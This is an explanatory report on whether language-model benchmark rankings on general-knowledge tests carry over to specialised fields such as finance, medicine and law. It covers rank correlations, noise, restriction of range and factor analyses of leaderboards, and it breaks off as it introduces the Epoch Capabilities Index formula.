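# Domain dependence of language-model performance: why results on general-knowledge text may not transfer to specialised fields

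## What it means for performance to depend on the field

A language model's performance depends on the field when it handles some kinds of specialised text and work better than others. Researchers also call these fields domains, and the usual examples are medicine, finance and law. Each has its own vocabulary, documents and standards for acceptable work. Some dependence is to be expected, since most people also find questions about drug interactions harder than questions about capital cities. A bigger problem for anyone choosing between models is that some may depend on the field more than others, so the model that scores highest on general tests may be the wrong choice for a hospital or a bank.

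A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible token, and training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually follows slightly more likely. The training text runs to trillions of tokens, most of them from the web, according to *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025). The model learns about a specialised field the same way it learns grammar. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız, 2025) gives the example of a sentence about machine learning that breaks off after "the use of an Experience". The next word is "Replay", which completes the name of a technique, and a model trained on enough papers about the subject will rank it among the most likely next words.

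A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Aspen Digital's *Benchmarks 101* (2025), a primer for journalists and policymakers, compares it to a standardised exam, typically with one dataset of prompts and another of expected answers. Every model gets the same questions, so comparing models is quick and cheap. *Benchmarks 101* also warns that a system with a high score may do very poorly if the task changes even slightly, and that companies increasingly use benchmark results in their marketing.

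Public rankings, or leaderboards, order models by these scores, and buyers consult them because there are too many models to try. *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, found that large companies increasingly use outside rankings as a first filter and then run their own trials. The firm invests in AI companies, but there is similar evidence from other sources. Microsoft tells customers of its model catalogue to compare and select models with a built-in leaderboard. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice of draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST, lists procurement among the decisions that good evaluation practice can inform. However, *The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026) reports interviews with eight computer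 science researchers, of whom five had known little or nothing about leaderboards and seven chose models mainly on colleagues' recommendations. The interviewees were students and postdocs, so they may not represent corporate buyers. Rankings do not necessarily determine the final purchase. They have more influence on the shortlist, where a model that ranks too low is excluded before a trial that might have shown its strength.

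### Subject, document form and task

Suppose a bank compares two models on a general quiz and then on loan agreements. The quiz consists of short multiple-choice questions about history and science. In the loan test, each model receives an eighty-page contract and has to draft a memo on what would put the borrower in default. The tests differ in subject matter, but also in the form of the documents, because the contract is long and full of defined terms and cross-references, and in the task, because the model has to write a memo instead of choosing an answer. If the model that led on the quiz falls behind on the loan test, the reason might be that it knows too little about finance. It might also be that the model handles long documents poorly or drafts weak memos, and either problem would show up just as well with an eighty-page manual on an unrelated subject.

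The bank sees only the total change in scores, so it cannot tell how much of the change comes from subject, form or task, however many contracts it adds to the test. To separate them, it would have to change one at a time, for instance by starting with short multiple-choice questions about lending. Even that may not be enough, because the effects may interact. Length, for example, might hurt a model only when the subject is unfamiliar. A fully crossed design, which tests every combination, deals with this, but even two versions each of subject, form and task require eight tests.

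Domain dependence is hard to define partly because researchers use "domain" to mean topic, genre, medium, style or any mixture of them, as Barrett, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can Humans Identify Domains?*. Even careful human readers find the boundaries between fields unclear. In the same study, twelve annotators labelled about 9,000 sentences by topic and by genre (the communicative purpose of a text, such as an interview or a textbook). On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.53 for genre on single sentences and 0.66 on five-sentence passages. For broad topics, agreement was about 0.52 in both cases.

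Subject and form vary separately, even if the line between them is blurred. When Wettig and colleagues sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, the overlap between the two labellings was about 0.10 on a scale from 0 (independent) to 1, so a page's topic is a poor guide to its format. Their effects can also differ in size. *What's in a Domain?* (van der Wees, Bisazza and colleagues, 2015) criticised most work on adapting machine translation for ignoring the distinction, and found that differences in topic explained only a limited part of the differences in translation quality between genres. Authorship identification, in which a program guesses who wrote a text, provides cleaner evidence. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023) describes an experiment by Goldstein-Stewart and colleagues (2009) that used a fully crossed collection of texts, with every topic represented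 in every genre. Programs trained on five topics and tested on a sixth were right 94% of the time. When the genre was unfamiliar instead, accuracy was 82%. Both experiments predate today's language models, so their figures should not be assumed to hold for those models, but the crossed design is the right one to copy.

Changing the task can change how models rank, even when the subject and form stay the same. Sharma and colleagues shuffled the answer options in MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test of general knowledge, or moved every correct answer to the same letter. The ranking of the models changed even though the questions were the same. So if models rank differently on a general quiz and a medical writing exercise, the difference may come from the task rather than from medicine.

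Tang and Yang (2024), in *Do We Need Domain-Specific Embedding Models?*, tried to separate the effect of the field from differences in task and text difficulty. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that software can find and group texts of similar meaning. Tang and Yang built a financial benchmark for such models with the same seven kinds of task as a general one, which partly holds the task constant. The documents still differed, with an average sentence length of 26.37 tokens in the financial benchmark and 18.20 in the general one. They therefore sorted the datasets into bands of similar difficulty, using four measures such as readability, and found that scores on finance remained lower within each band. This is a serious attempt at a control, but sentence complexity is only one aspect of form. The comparison within bands also used the average score of all seven models,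 so it bears on why models in general did worse on finance, but not on why some of them ranked differently on the two benchmarks.

### Level shift and rank shift

Moving to a new field can change models' scores in two ways. In a level shift, all the models score lower (or higher) but keep the same order. In a rank shift, the order changes. The table gives a made-up example, with two possible results for Model B in the new field.

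| | General test | Field test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 80 |
| Model B, if the order holds | 85 | 75 |
| Model B, if the order reverses | 85 | 83 |

The interaction measures how much the gap between two models, A and B, depends on the field. It is A's lead on the general test minus A's lead in the field. For example, A might lead by 5 points on the general test and score 80 in the field. If B scores 75 in the field, A leads by 5 points there too, and the interaction is 5 − 5 = 0. If B scores 83, A's lead in the field is −3, and the interaction is 5 − (−3) = 8.

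An interaction can occur without a reversal. If B scores 79 in the field, A's lead shrinks from 5 points to 1, which makes the interaction 4, but A is still the better choice. The lead in the field equals the general lead minus the interaction, so the order reverses only when the interaction is larger than the general lead. A small interaction can therefore reverse a lead of half a point, but few are large enough to reverse a lead of 20 points. The size of an interaction also depends on the scoring scale, because gaps tend to shrink as scores approach 100. A reversal is stronger evidence that performance depends on the field, because no rescaling that keeps higher scores higher can undo it.

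Someone who uses the general ranking to choose between A and B will choose wrongly only if the order reverses in the specialised field. If B scores 75 there, A is still the right choice, although its general score greatly overstates how well it will do. If B scores 83, the general ranking still favours A, which makes 20 errors in every hundred cases, while B makes 17.

Someone deciding whether to use any model at all needs to know how accurate the models are in the field. A's error rate doubles from 10% on the general test to 20% in the field, whether or not B overtakes it. If the work demands 85% accuracy, neither model is accurate enough in either version of the example. With these invented numbers, the drop in accuracy between the general test and the field is the bigger loss, at 10 points for A, compared with the 3 points lost by choosing A when B is better.

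Real results can show both an overall drop in scores and an interaction between model and field. All seven models that Tang and Yang tested scored lower on finance than on the general benchmark. The leader on the general benchmark, bge-en-icl, fell from 71.67 to 63.09, while e5-mistral-7b-instruct fell only from 66.63 to 64.75 and so scored higher on finance. The lead of bge-en-icl over e5-mistral-7b-instruct therefore went from 5.04 points to −1.66, an interaction of 6.70 points.

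A reversal of that size might reflect the field, or it might be luck, since a benchmark is only a sample of the tasks it could have included. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, drew thousands of random subsets of tasks from a 500-task programming benchmark and re-ranked its 173 entries on each subset. The two entries tied for first place each kept it in only about 30% of the draws, and the benchmark could not settle the order of a top group of 13 entries. Two models from such a group could easily swap places between a general and a medical test by chance.

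Good evidence from neighbouring areas suggests that models' scores often change between datasets while their ranking stays much the same. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) recounts how researchers in 2019 recreated the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard collections of labelled pictures, and found that the ranking of models carried over to the new pictures but their accuracy scores did not. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) similarly concludes that ImageNet scores are a poor guide to accuracy on other picture collections, though models that do well on ImageNet tend to do well elsewhere. With text, *SHELF* (2026) compared 24 embedding models on sorting documents by subject. Their ranking on an artificial collection resembled their ranking on two natural ones, and the agreement persisted when the researchers recast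 the task as search, clustering or matching pairs. In medicine, *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (2026) found that rankings of algorithms on patient records agreed by 76% to 92% across tasks and datasets.

It is less clear how far this should reassure a buyer of language models. The patient-record study stayed within one field, and the recreated picture tests kept the same subject and task. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* cites Shi and colleagues (2023) to add that rankings are stable only when all the models have learned from the same data. Competing language models have not, because each developer assembles its own training text, and one may have included far more medicine or law than another.

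### From adapting one model to comparing many

*Don't Stop Pretraining* (Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) examined whether a single general model could serve every field. The researchers started with RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in hidden words across 160 gigabytes of English text, and continued that training on text from one field at a time: biomedical papers, computer science papers, news or Amazon reviews. This extra round, which they called domain-adaptive pretraining, helped most in fields whose text was very different from RoBERTa's original training text. The score rose from 63.0 to 75.4 on identifying why one computer science paper cites another, but stayed at 93.9 on sorting news stories by topic.

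The same experiments showed that a field is a coarse category, since two tasks within it can differ enough for extra training on the text of one to hurt performance on the other. RoBERTa scored 81.9 on one biomedical task without extra training, but 80.4 after extra training on the text of a different biomedical task.

Gururangan and colleagues compared a model with adapted copies of itself, so the question of how rival models rank did not arise. It arises now because general models are trained on broader text. RoBERTa was trained on encyclopedia and news articles, literary works and web content, which included little that resembled biomedical papers. The training text of today's general models covers almost every field, which is why Tang and Yang could ask in 2024 whether specialised embedding models were still necessary. Wettig and colleagues measured that coverage in a cleaned sample of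 200 billion tokens from the web. Finance and business made up 7.5% of the text, health 6.5%, and crime and law 3.1%. Sorted by form, the same text was 22.9% personal blogs, 2.7% academic writing, 2.1% structured data and 0.6% legal notices. This is a research collection, and commercial developers choose their own mix. But if the proportions are at all typical, a general model's training data includes a good deal of text about a specialised field and rather little in the forms that professionals use.

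## How a change in model ranking is measured

Researchers usually measure how much a model ranking changes between two fields by calculating a rank correlation. It ranges from −1, when one order is the reverse of the other, to 1, when the two are identical. When it is near 0, a model's rank in one field is no guide to its rank in the other. Level shifts don't affect a rank correlation because they leave the order unchanged. Rank correlations are simple to calculate, but a low value is easy to misread because it can have causes unrelated to the field.

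### Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau

Spearman's rho depends on how far each model moves. If n models have no tied scores, and d is the difference between a model's two ranks, then

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's rank correlation is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation calculated on ranks instead of scores. According to *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026), the advantage of using ranks is that the result doesn't depend on the size of the raw scores.

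Kendall's tau counts pairs of models. A pair is concordant if the same model leads on both tests and discordant if the lead changes hands. Since n models make n(n − 1)/2 pairs,

tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2)

The seven embedding models that Tang and Yang scored on a general and a financial benchmark make a convenient example.

| Model | General score | Finance score | General rank | Finance rank | d² |
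|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bge-en-icl | 71.67 | 63.09 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| gte-Qwen2-1.5B-instruct | 67.16 | 59.98 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| e5-mistral-7b-instruct | 66.63 | 64.75 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| bge-large-en-v1.5 | 64.23 | 58.95 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| text-embedding-3-small | 62.26 | 61.36 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| instructor-base | 59.54 | 54.79 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| all-MiniLM-L12-v2 | 56.53 | 54.31 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 14, so rho is 1 − 84/336 = 0.75. Four of the 21 pairs are discordant, because e5-mistral-7b-instruct and text-embedding-3-small each overtake two models. Tau is therefore (17 − 4)/21, or about 0.62. Both figures are new calculations from the published scores and do not appear in the paper. Someone who used the general ranking to pick the better of two of these models for finance would be right for the 17 concordant pairs, or 81% of the total.

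Tau and rho can differ on how serious a change is, because rho squares the distance each model moves and so gives a single long fall more weight. Suppose the leader of seven models drops to last place and the others keep their order. Six pairs are then discordant, so tau is 0.43, while rho is 0.25. If instead the top three models reverse their order and the next three do the same, six pairs are again discordant and tau is still 0.43, but rho is 0.71.

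A cut-off for "high" agreement that suits one measure will not suit another. Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) compared dozens of benchmarks in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* and found that Pearson correlations between scores were about 0.2 higher than Kendall's tau on the same data. The embedding models fit that pattern, with a Pearson correlation of 0.83. Earlier researchers had no common standard and used cut-offs of 0.7 or 0.8, with one group applying 0.8 to both rank and score correlations.

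### The claim that the two rankings are unrelated

Tang and Yang concluded instead that performance on the general benchmark "is not correlated" with performance on the financial one. A later version, *FinMTEB* (Tang and Yang, 2025), describes the correlation as limited. Both conclusions are based on a separate rho for each of the seven kinds of task, rather than one for the average scores. The values are −0.80 for classification, −0.70 for clustering, −0.30 for classifying pairs of texts, −0.10 for reranking search results, 0.30 for retrieval, 0.30 for judging sentence similarity and 0.60 for summarisation. None is statistically significant. The p-value, the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the rankings were unrelated, ranges from 0.10 to 0.87, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

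Both versions describe a comparison of seven models, but these p-values fit five. A rho of −0.80 has a p-value of 0.10 with five models, as published, but about 0.03 with seven, which would be significant. The correlations also suggest five models, because all of them are exact tenths. If there are no ties, five models can produce only exact tenths, and no value possible with seven would round to any of the published correlations.

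Five models are too few for this kind of test. Under the standard approximation, which reproduces the published p-values, rho must exceed 0.88 to be significant, and the only possible values above that are 0.9 and 1. An exact count is stricter. Five models can be ranked in 120 orders, and ten of those give a rho of 0.9 or more in either direction, so a rho of 0.9 has a p-value of 0.083 and only perfect agreement or perfect reversal is significant. The required rho falls to about 0.79 with seven models, 0.65 with ten and 0.45 with twenty.

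A rank correlation (rho) from so few models is imprecise, so a non-significant result does not show that the rankings are unrelated. For an observed rho of 0.30 from five models, an approximate 95% confidence interval runs from −0.79 to 0.93, which is consistent with anything from near-reversal to near-perfect agreement. *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026) reports a rho of 0.643 between MMLU scores and its test of how well models' confidence matches their accuracy. With only eight models, the interval ran from −0.11 to 0.93, so the paper makes no claim about how its overall scores relate to outside benchmarks.

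The overall rho of 0.75 is similarly uncertain. Its interval, calculated in the same way, runs from about −0.01 to 0.96, and its exact p-value is 0.066. The Pearson correlation of 0.83 is significant, with a p-value of about 0.02. The best estimate from the average scores is therefore substantial agreement, but seven models are too few to determine how much.

The general ranking may well be a poor guide to individual financial tasks. If it matched the ranking on each task as well as it matches the ranking on the average, most of the seven per-task values should be positive, but four are negative and the mean of all seven is −0.10. The values also vary about as much as they would if the five models were ordered at random, with a standard deviation of 0.53 against an expected 0.50. But a score on one kind of task draws on fewer datasets than the overall average, so some of the disagreement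 with the general ranking is probably noise.

### How noise lowers a correlation

Very small differences in score can have a large effect on rho. The 2025 paper lists English-only finance scores for five of the seven models, and two of those scores differ from the 2024 ones. Comparing the 2025 finance scores with the models' general scores gives a rho of 0.90. But bge-en-icl and bge-large-en-v1.5 are only 0.08 points apart on finance, and if they swapped places, rho would fall to 0.70.

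The reliability of a test is the share of the variation in models' scores that reflects real differences between them, from 0 (all luck) to 1 (no luck). Researchers can estimate it by splitting the questions into two random halves and correlating the models' scores on them. Each half is less reliable than the full test because it is shorter, so they adjust the correlation, r, upwards with the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r). A correlation of 0.54, for example, gives a reliability of 0.70.

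Noise in either test pulls the correlation between them towards zero:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If the true correlation between a general test and a medical one is 0.9, and their reliabilities are 0.7 and 0.8, the observed correlation will be about 0.9 × √(0.7 × 0.8) = 0.67. With these reliabilities, even two tests of the same ability would correlate at only about 0.75. Most of the shortfall from 1 is therefore due to noise, and a reader who overlooks this might overestimate how much the ranking changes in medicine. Perlitz and colleagues argue that if a benchmark cannot reliably separate its own top three models, there is no reason to expect another benchmark to rank them in the same order.

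Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities gives an estimate of the true correlation, but the reliabilities are themselves estimates, and errors in them can make the result impossible. In the medical example, reliabilities estimated at 0.5 and 0.6 would give a corrected correlation of 1.22. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies this correction to Spearman correlations, for which the formula is only an approximation. *Measured or Real?* (2026) applied it to the correlation between two measures within each of 100 classes of pictures, and the result went beyond 1 or −1 in 70 of them. The correction did help when reliability was well estimated, cutting the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048 in a simulation with 500 units. Studies of language models rarely have 500 models, and a reliability estimated from seven will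 be little better than a guess, so the formula is more useful as a warning about low correlations than as a way to correct them.

Longer tests reduce noise, but the length required depends on how close the models are. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) found that small samples of a benchmark agreed with the full version more often when the models were further apart. *STRABLE* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, derived the expected tau between two independent benchmarks of equal size. As the benchmarks grow, disagreement shrinks exponentially, at a rate that depends only on the pair of models hardest to tell apart. One near-tie can therefore keep tau below 1 long after the rest of the order has settled. Finance clustering, where the published rho was −0.70, may have several near-ties, since four of the five models lie within 0.8 points of one another in the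 2025 results.

### Why the top of the ranking agrees less

Suppose a general test and a specialised test rank a thousand models in the same order, except that the top ten are reversed. Across all thousand models, Spearman's rho is 0.999998 and Kendall's tau is 0.9998. Among the top ten, both are −1. Despite the almost perfect overall correlation, a buyer choosing from those ten for specialised work would do better on average by picking at random than by following the general ranking.

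Real tests do not behave so neatly, but correlations do fall when the models are similar. Statisticians call this restriction of range. If r is the correlation across all models, and u is the spread of a narrower group's scores on the first test as a fraction of the full spread, the correlation within the group is approximately

r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If the correlation between two tests is 0.9, it falls to about 0.38 in a group of models whose scores are only a fifth as spread out. The tests still typically disagree about a model by the same amount, but that amount is larger relative to the remaining differences between models.

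Using results published up to January 2024, Perlitz and colleagues found that benchmarks agreed less about models adjacent in rank than about the same number of models drawn at random, and that the difference grew as the groups got smaller. Average tau was just below 0.5 among the weakest models, below 0.2 in the middle of the ranking and about 0.3 at the top. The weakest models' scores were also the most spread out, which probably helps explain why benchmarks agreed most about them. The top three models were almost never the same from one benchmark to another. These models are now old, but the effect is not specific to them.

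Rankings of a broad set of models on different tests agree partly because large models beat small ones at almost everything. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the average correlation (rho) between the subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after an adjustment for model size. The part removed by the adjustment is of little use to a buyer who has already ruled out small models.

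Easy tests also restrict the range of scores. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) found correlations of 0.8 or more between some benchmarks and the performance they were used to predict, but on chat, where every model scored between 90% and 95%, the correlations were low. A low correlation among leading models or a high one across a large leaderboard is therefore only weak evidence about whether the field matters.

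For a shortlist, a more useful measure is the number of top models the two tests share. In the embedding example, the general and finance benchmarks share two of their top three models. In the finance top three, text-embedding-3-small, which ranks fifth on the general benchmark, replaces gte-Qwen2-1.5B-instruct.

### What a claim of rank shift should report

The first thing to check is the number of models. Perlitz and colleagues recommend at least ten, chosen at random from the whole range, with separate results for groups of closely ranked models. When they used small sets, tau varied with the models drawn, with a standard deviation approaching 0.25. For one pair of benchmarks, it ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99. The number of models can also be misleading if many of them are closely related. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models from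 31 families and calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole families, since models within a family tend to have similar scores.

Each rank also needs a measure of uncertainty, which researchers can get by redrawing the tasks as Xu and colleagues did. *RehearsalBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models can predict the effects of changes inside a company, comes fairly close to full reporting. It compares 12 models' ranking on the benchmark with their ranking on real changes and finds a rho of 0.92. Shuffling the scores 10,000 times gave a p-value of 0.0002. The paper also explains that the largest move, a model's fall from second to fifth, occurred because the models ranked fourth to eighth had such close scores that small differences reordered them. Excluding two changes at US banks lowered rho to 0.73. However, the confidence interval treats the benchmark ranking as exact,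 so it leaves out the uncertainty in that ranking.

A correlation between model rankings in two fields is hard to interpret without a baseline, ideally the correlation between two tests in the same field. Suppose the rankings from a general test and a medical test have a tau of 0.65. If the rankings from two medical tests have a tau of 0.90, moving to medicine probably changes the ranking. If they also have a tau of 0.65, there is no sign that the field affects it.

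Baseline agreement is often lower than one might expect. *Benchmark^2* (2026) found that AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, had a tau of only 0.62 to 0.71 with other mathematics benchmarks, while two tests of general reasoning reached 0.85. Desai and colleagues found that rankings on two benchmarks for the same ability, such as reasoning, often agreed no better than rankings on benchmarks for different abilities. The baseline tests should also be similar in format, because in the same study, sharing a scoring format (multiple choice, for example) predicted agreement about twice as strongly as measuring the same ability (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138).

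Two evaluations may rank the same models differently even when they use the same benchmark. When Desai and colleagues compared their results with those of HELM, an earlier evaluation project, the average rho was 0.74 on ten benchmarks and 0.25 on four others. On those four, many answers were in a form that the scoring software could not match. These averages are rough because only three models appeared in both projects, and the researchers had picked out the four benchmarks because the two projects' rankings disagreed on them.

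There is no second financial benchmark for the embedding models, but the general benchmarks studied by Perlitz and colleagues are a rough substitute, rough because they test models that write text. When seven of them were compared in pairs on 20 randomly chosen models, tau ranged from 0.36 to 0.87 and averaged about 0.71. The tau of 0.62 between the general and financial embedding benchmarks is lower than 18 of those 21 values. But it is within their range, and with only seven embedding models, a gap of about 0.1 from the average could easily be chance. A better test would score more embedding models on two independent financial benchmarks and check whether those agree with each other clearly more than either agrees with the general one.

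## How much ability is shared across fields

Public benchmarks tend to rank models in much the same order, even when they test quite different things. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published statistics on 17 benchmarks in its *benchmark correlations*. The median rank correlation is 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. The shortfall from perfect agreement within a category (0.21) is therefore about two-thirds of the shortfall across categories (0.32). These figures are rough because some benchmarks have only a handful of models in common, and because the models vary widely in strength, which raises correlations.

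This much agreement suggests that most of the differences between models come from a single general ability, which researchers call the general factor. If this factor is strong enough, a hospital or a bank could rely on the general ranking and skip the specialised tests.

### How factor analysis works

Psychologists developed factor analysis to find out whether people's scores on many tests reflect a few underlying abilities. The simplest version gives each language model one general ability, g, and treats its score on benchmark j as

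score on benchmark j = λ_j × g + e_j

The scores and g are standardised to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across models. The loading, λ_j, measures how strongly scores on benchmark j depend on g. The term e_j includes everything else that affects the scores, such as luck and any ability that no other benchmark tests.

If the e terms of different benchmarks are unrelated, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. A general quiz with a loading of 0.9 and a finance test with a loading of 0.8 should correlate at 0.72. The square of a loading is the share of the variation in scores that g accounts for, which is 64% for this finance test. In practice, researchers start from the correlations and use software to find the loadings that best reproduce them.

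A separate ability in finance would show up as extra correlation among finance tests. Three finance tests with loadings of 0.8 on g should correlate with one another at 0.64. If they correlate at 0.85, they have something in common besides g, and the analysis needs a second factor. With only one finance test, any separate financial ability goes into e and can't be distinguished from luck. A set of benchmarks with a single medical test therefore cannot reveal a medical factor, however important medical ability may be.

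Adding factors always improves the fit a little, so researchers need a rule for when to stop. In parallel analysis, a common rule, they generate random scores for the same number of models and benchmarks, then keep only the factors that account for more variation than factors from the random data.

### One factor across twelve benchmarks

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed the Artificial Analysis leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. The leaderboard's operator runs every model through the same tests under the same conditions. The data cover 421 model configurations and twelve benchmarks. A configuration is one model at one setting, such as high or low reasoning effort, so a model can appear several times. For the main tests, Zhu used only the 96 configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks.

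Eight of the benchmarks cover areas such as science questions, coding and long documents. Zhu calls the other four economic because they imitate paid work. These four include GDPval, in which judges compare models' work on professional tasks, and τ³-Banking, which tests multi-step banking procedures.

The rank correlation between every pair of benchmarks was positive, with a mean of 0.79. The economic benchmarks agreed with the academic ones almost as closely as with one another. Parallel analysis kept one factor, which accounted for as much variation as 9.53 of the twelve benchmarks, where random data would rarely exceed 1.79. The second factor accounted for 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57, so the economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) also found a single factor,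 which accounted for 75% of the total variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. They used data from the same leaderboard, so the two results are not independent.

Zhu reports that the general factor accounts for 74.5% of common variance, the part of the variation that the benchmarks share. Parallel analysis supported only one factor, but Zhu used three to calculate this share because with one it would be 100% by definition. The share rose to 90.2% when Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, and to 94.5% with ranks instead of scores. The percentage depends heavily on the method, but the general factor accounts for most of the common variance in every version.

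In the three-factor version, after an adjustment for release date, all four economic benchmarks loaded most heavily on the same factor. This factor may not be specific to professional work, because a quiz on broad knowledge had a loading of 0.69 on it, higher than the banking test's 0.54.

Even a factor too weak to pass parallel analysis may help predict scores. Zhu tested this by hiding one economic benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81%. Using three factors instead of the average reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 on the standardised scale (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). The error fell by an average of 0.048 on the eight non-economic benchmarks, so the extra factors are not specific to economic work.

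The improvement also depended on the prediction method. Two kinds of linear regression did better with three factors than with the average, but two tree-based methods, which predict by repeatedly splitting the models into groups, did worse with three factors. Zhu gives more weight to the linear methods because they predicted more accurately. That is reasonable with so few configurations, but the plan Zhu fixed in advance did not specify which method's results would take priority.

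The 77% figure is probably too optimistic for a buyer. Each time Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three remained among the predictors, so the average already included similar work. A leaderboard of academic tests would not include such work. Zhu did not run the harder test of hiding all four at once.

### Medicine, law and accounting in a single exam

None of Zhu's benchmarks is specifically about medicine or law. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) covers both fields. It compares 56 subjects of the MMLU exam, using 4,272 models' answers to 13,232 questions. All the questions are multiple-choice with four options, so the task stays the same while the subject changes. This comes closer to isolating the effect of subject matter than comparing unrelated benchmarks does.

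Xie and colleagues estimated each model's ability in each of 56 subjects, and a general ability that is as close as possible, on average, to those 56 abilities. The table compares the models' rankings in seven subjects with their general ranking. The last column, calculated from rho for this report, gives the typical (root-mean-square) difference between a model's two ranks.

| Subject | Rho with the general ranking | Typical difference, in places out of 4,272 |
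|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 1.000 | under 40 |
| College medicine | 0.997 | about 100 |
| Professional accounting | 0.995 | about 120 |
| Professional law | 0.993 | about 150 |
| Professional medicine | 0.988 | about 190 |
| Machine learning | 0.847 | about 680 |
| College mathematics | 0.442 | about 1,300 |

Model rankings match almost perfectly in medicine, law and accounting. This is the best evidence that changing the subject of a multiple-choice exam hardly changes the ranking. Still, with a rho of 0.993 among thousands of models, a model could typically move 150 places, which would matter a lot to someone choosing between closely ranked models.

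College mathematics is harder to interpret. Noise from a short test cannot fully explain its poor match with the general ranking, because college physics has the fewest questions of any subject (91) and still reached 0.928. Difficulty may matter more. On most questions in high school mathematics and abstract algebra, fewer than half the models were right, and when many models are guessing, their order is largely luck. However, several mathematics and physics subjects departed from the general ranking in a similar direction, which luck alone would not produce, so some models probably have a separate strength in quantitative work. A poor match does not always indicate specialised content, though, since the subject "global facts" reached only 0.697.

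The near-perfect matches are partly due to the method, because Xie and colleagues' estimator includes a penalty that pulls each subject's ranking towards the general one. This is a sensible way to reduce noise, but it can make subjects look more alike than they are. The penalty does not affect the raw scores, where correlations between subjects ranged from 0.489 to 0.991, with a median of 0.916. These correlations are still high, even though noise will have lowered them.

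The choice of models is a more serious problem for a buyer. About 98% are community variants, made by outside developers who retrained or merged a small number of base models. Variants of the same base share much of their knowledge of law and medicine, so their rankings are less likely to change from field to field than those of competing models trained on different text. The models are also old and mostly small. Half have around 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and the top 20 includes Qwen2-72B, which dates from 2024.

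Contamination may also have raised the correlations. A model trained on the exam questions would do well in every subject, and this would look like general ability in the analysis. Of the top 20 models, 17 belong to a single series whose unusually strong results had already prompted questions on the leaderboard's discussion page.

### The part that comes from size and age

The general factor may partly reflect model size or age, since larger and newer models usually do better. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis by Ryan Kearns, tested the effect of size on 19 reasoning tasks. Kearns fitted a curve that predicted scores on each task from the number of parameters, then analysed the differences between the actual and predicted scores. The largest dimension accounted for 62% of the variation in the original scores and 49% of the variation in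 these differences. The average correlation between tasks also fell. Size therefore explains some of the agreement between tasks but leaves much of it unexplained.

In the thesis, the largest factor accounts for 72% of the shared variation in a standard model, but only 41% in Kearns's preferred model, which includes size and rescales the scores. A version that rescales the scores but leaves out size also gives 41%, so the drop comes from the rescaling. These figures are easy to misread, and Zhu admits to having done so when setting a threshold for the 2026 study.

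Most developers of leading models do not publish parameter counts, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. Date explained about half of the variation in models' scores on the general factor. Adjusting for date lowered the factor's share of common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the interval for this drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the true drop could be large or zero. Zhu recommends that buyers compare models released around the same time, since a ranking that mixes old and new models largely reflects their age.

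The variation left after the general factor does not divide neatly by field. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors among 60 models and 44 tasks. They used a different rule for choosing the number of factors and a wider range of tasks, and both can affect the count. None of the eight belongs to a single field such as medicine or law, although one they labelled "Domain QA" may reflect specialised knowledge. A test on legal contracts shared a factor with a test of whether two sentences from the news mean the same thing. Two question-answering tests, one on graduate-level science and one on trivia, had different factors. The tasks seemed to group much more by what a model had to do with the text than by the text's subject.

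Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* similarly describes one dominant dimension and a much weaker second one. Models that score high on the second dimension are good at agentic tasks, which involve many steps and tool use, but weaker at vision and mathematics. Differences in training may explain some of this unevenness, since *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025) found essentially one dimension after every model was given the same training on a task.

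### Epoch AI's general and field-specific indices

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts the idea of a single general ability to practical use. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one scale, so that people can compare models that did not take the same tests. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

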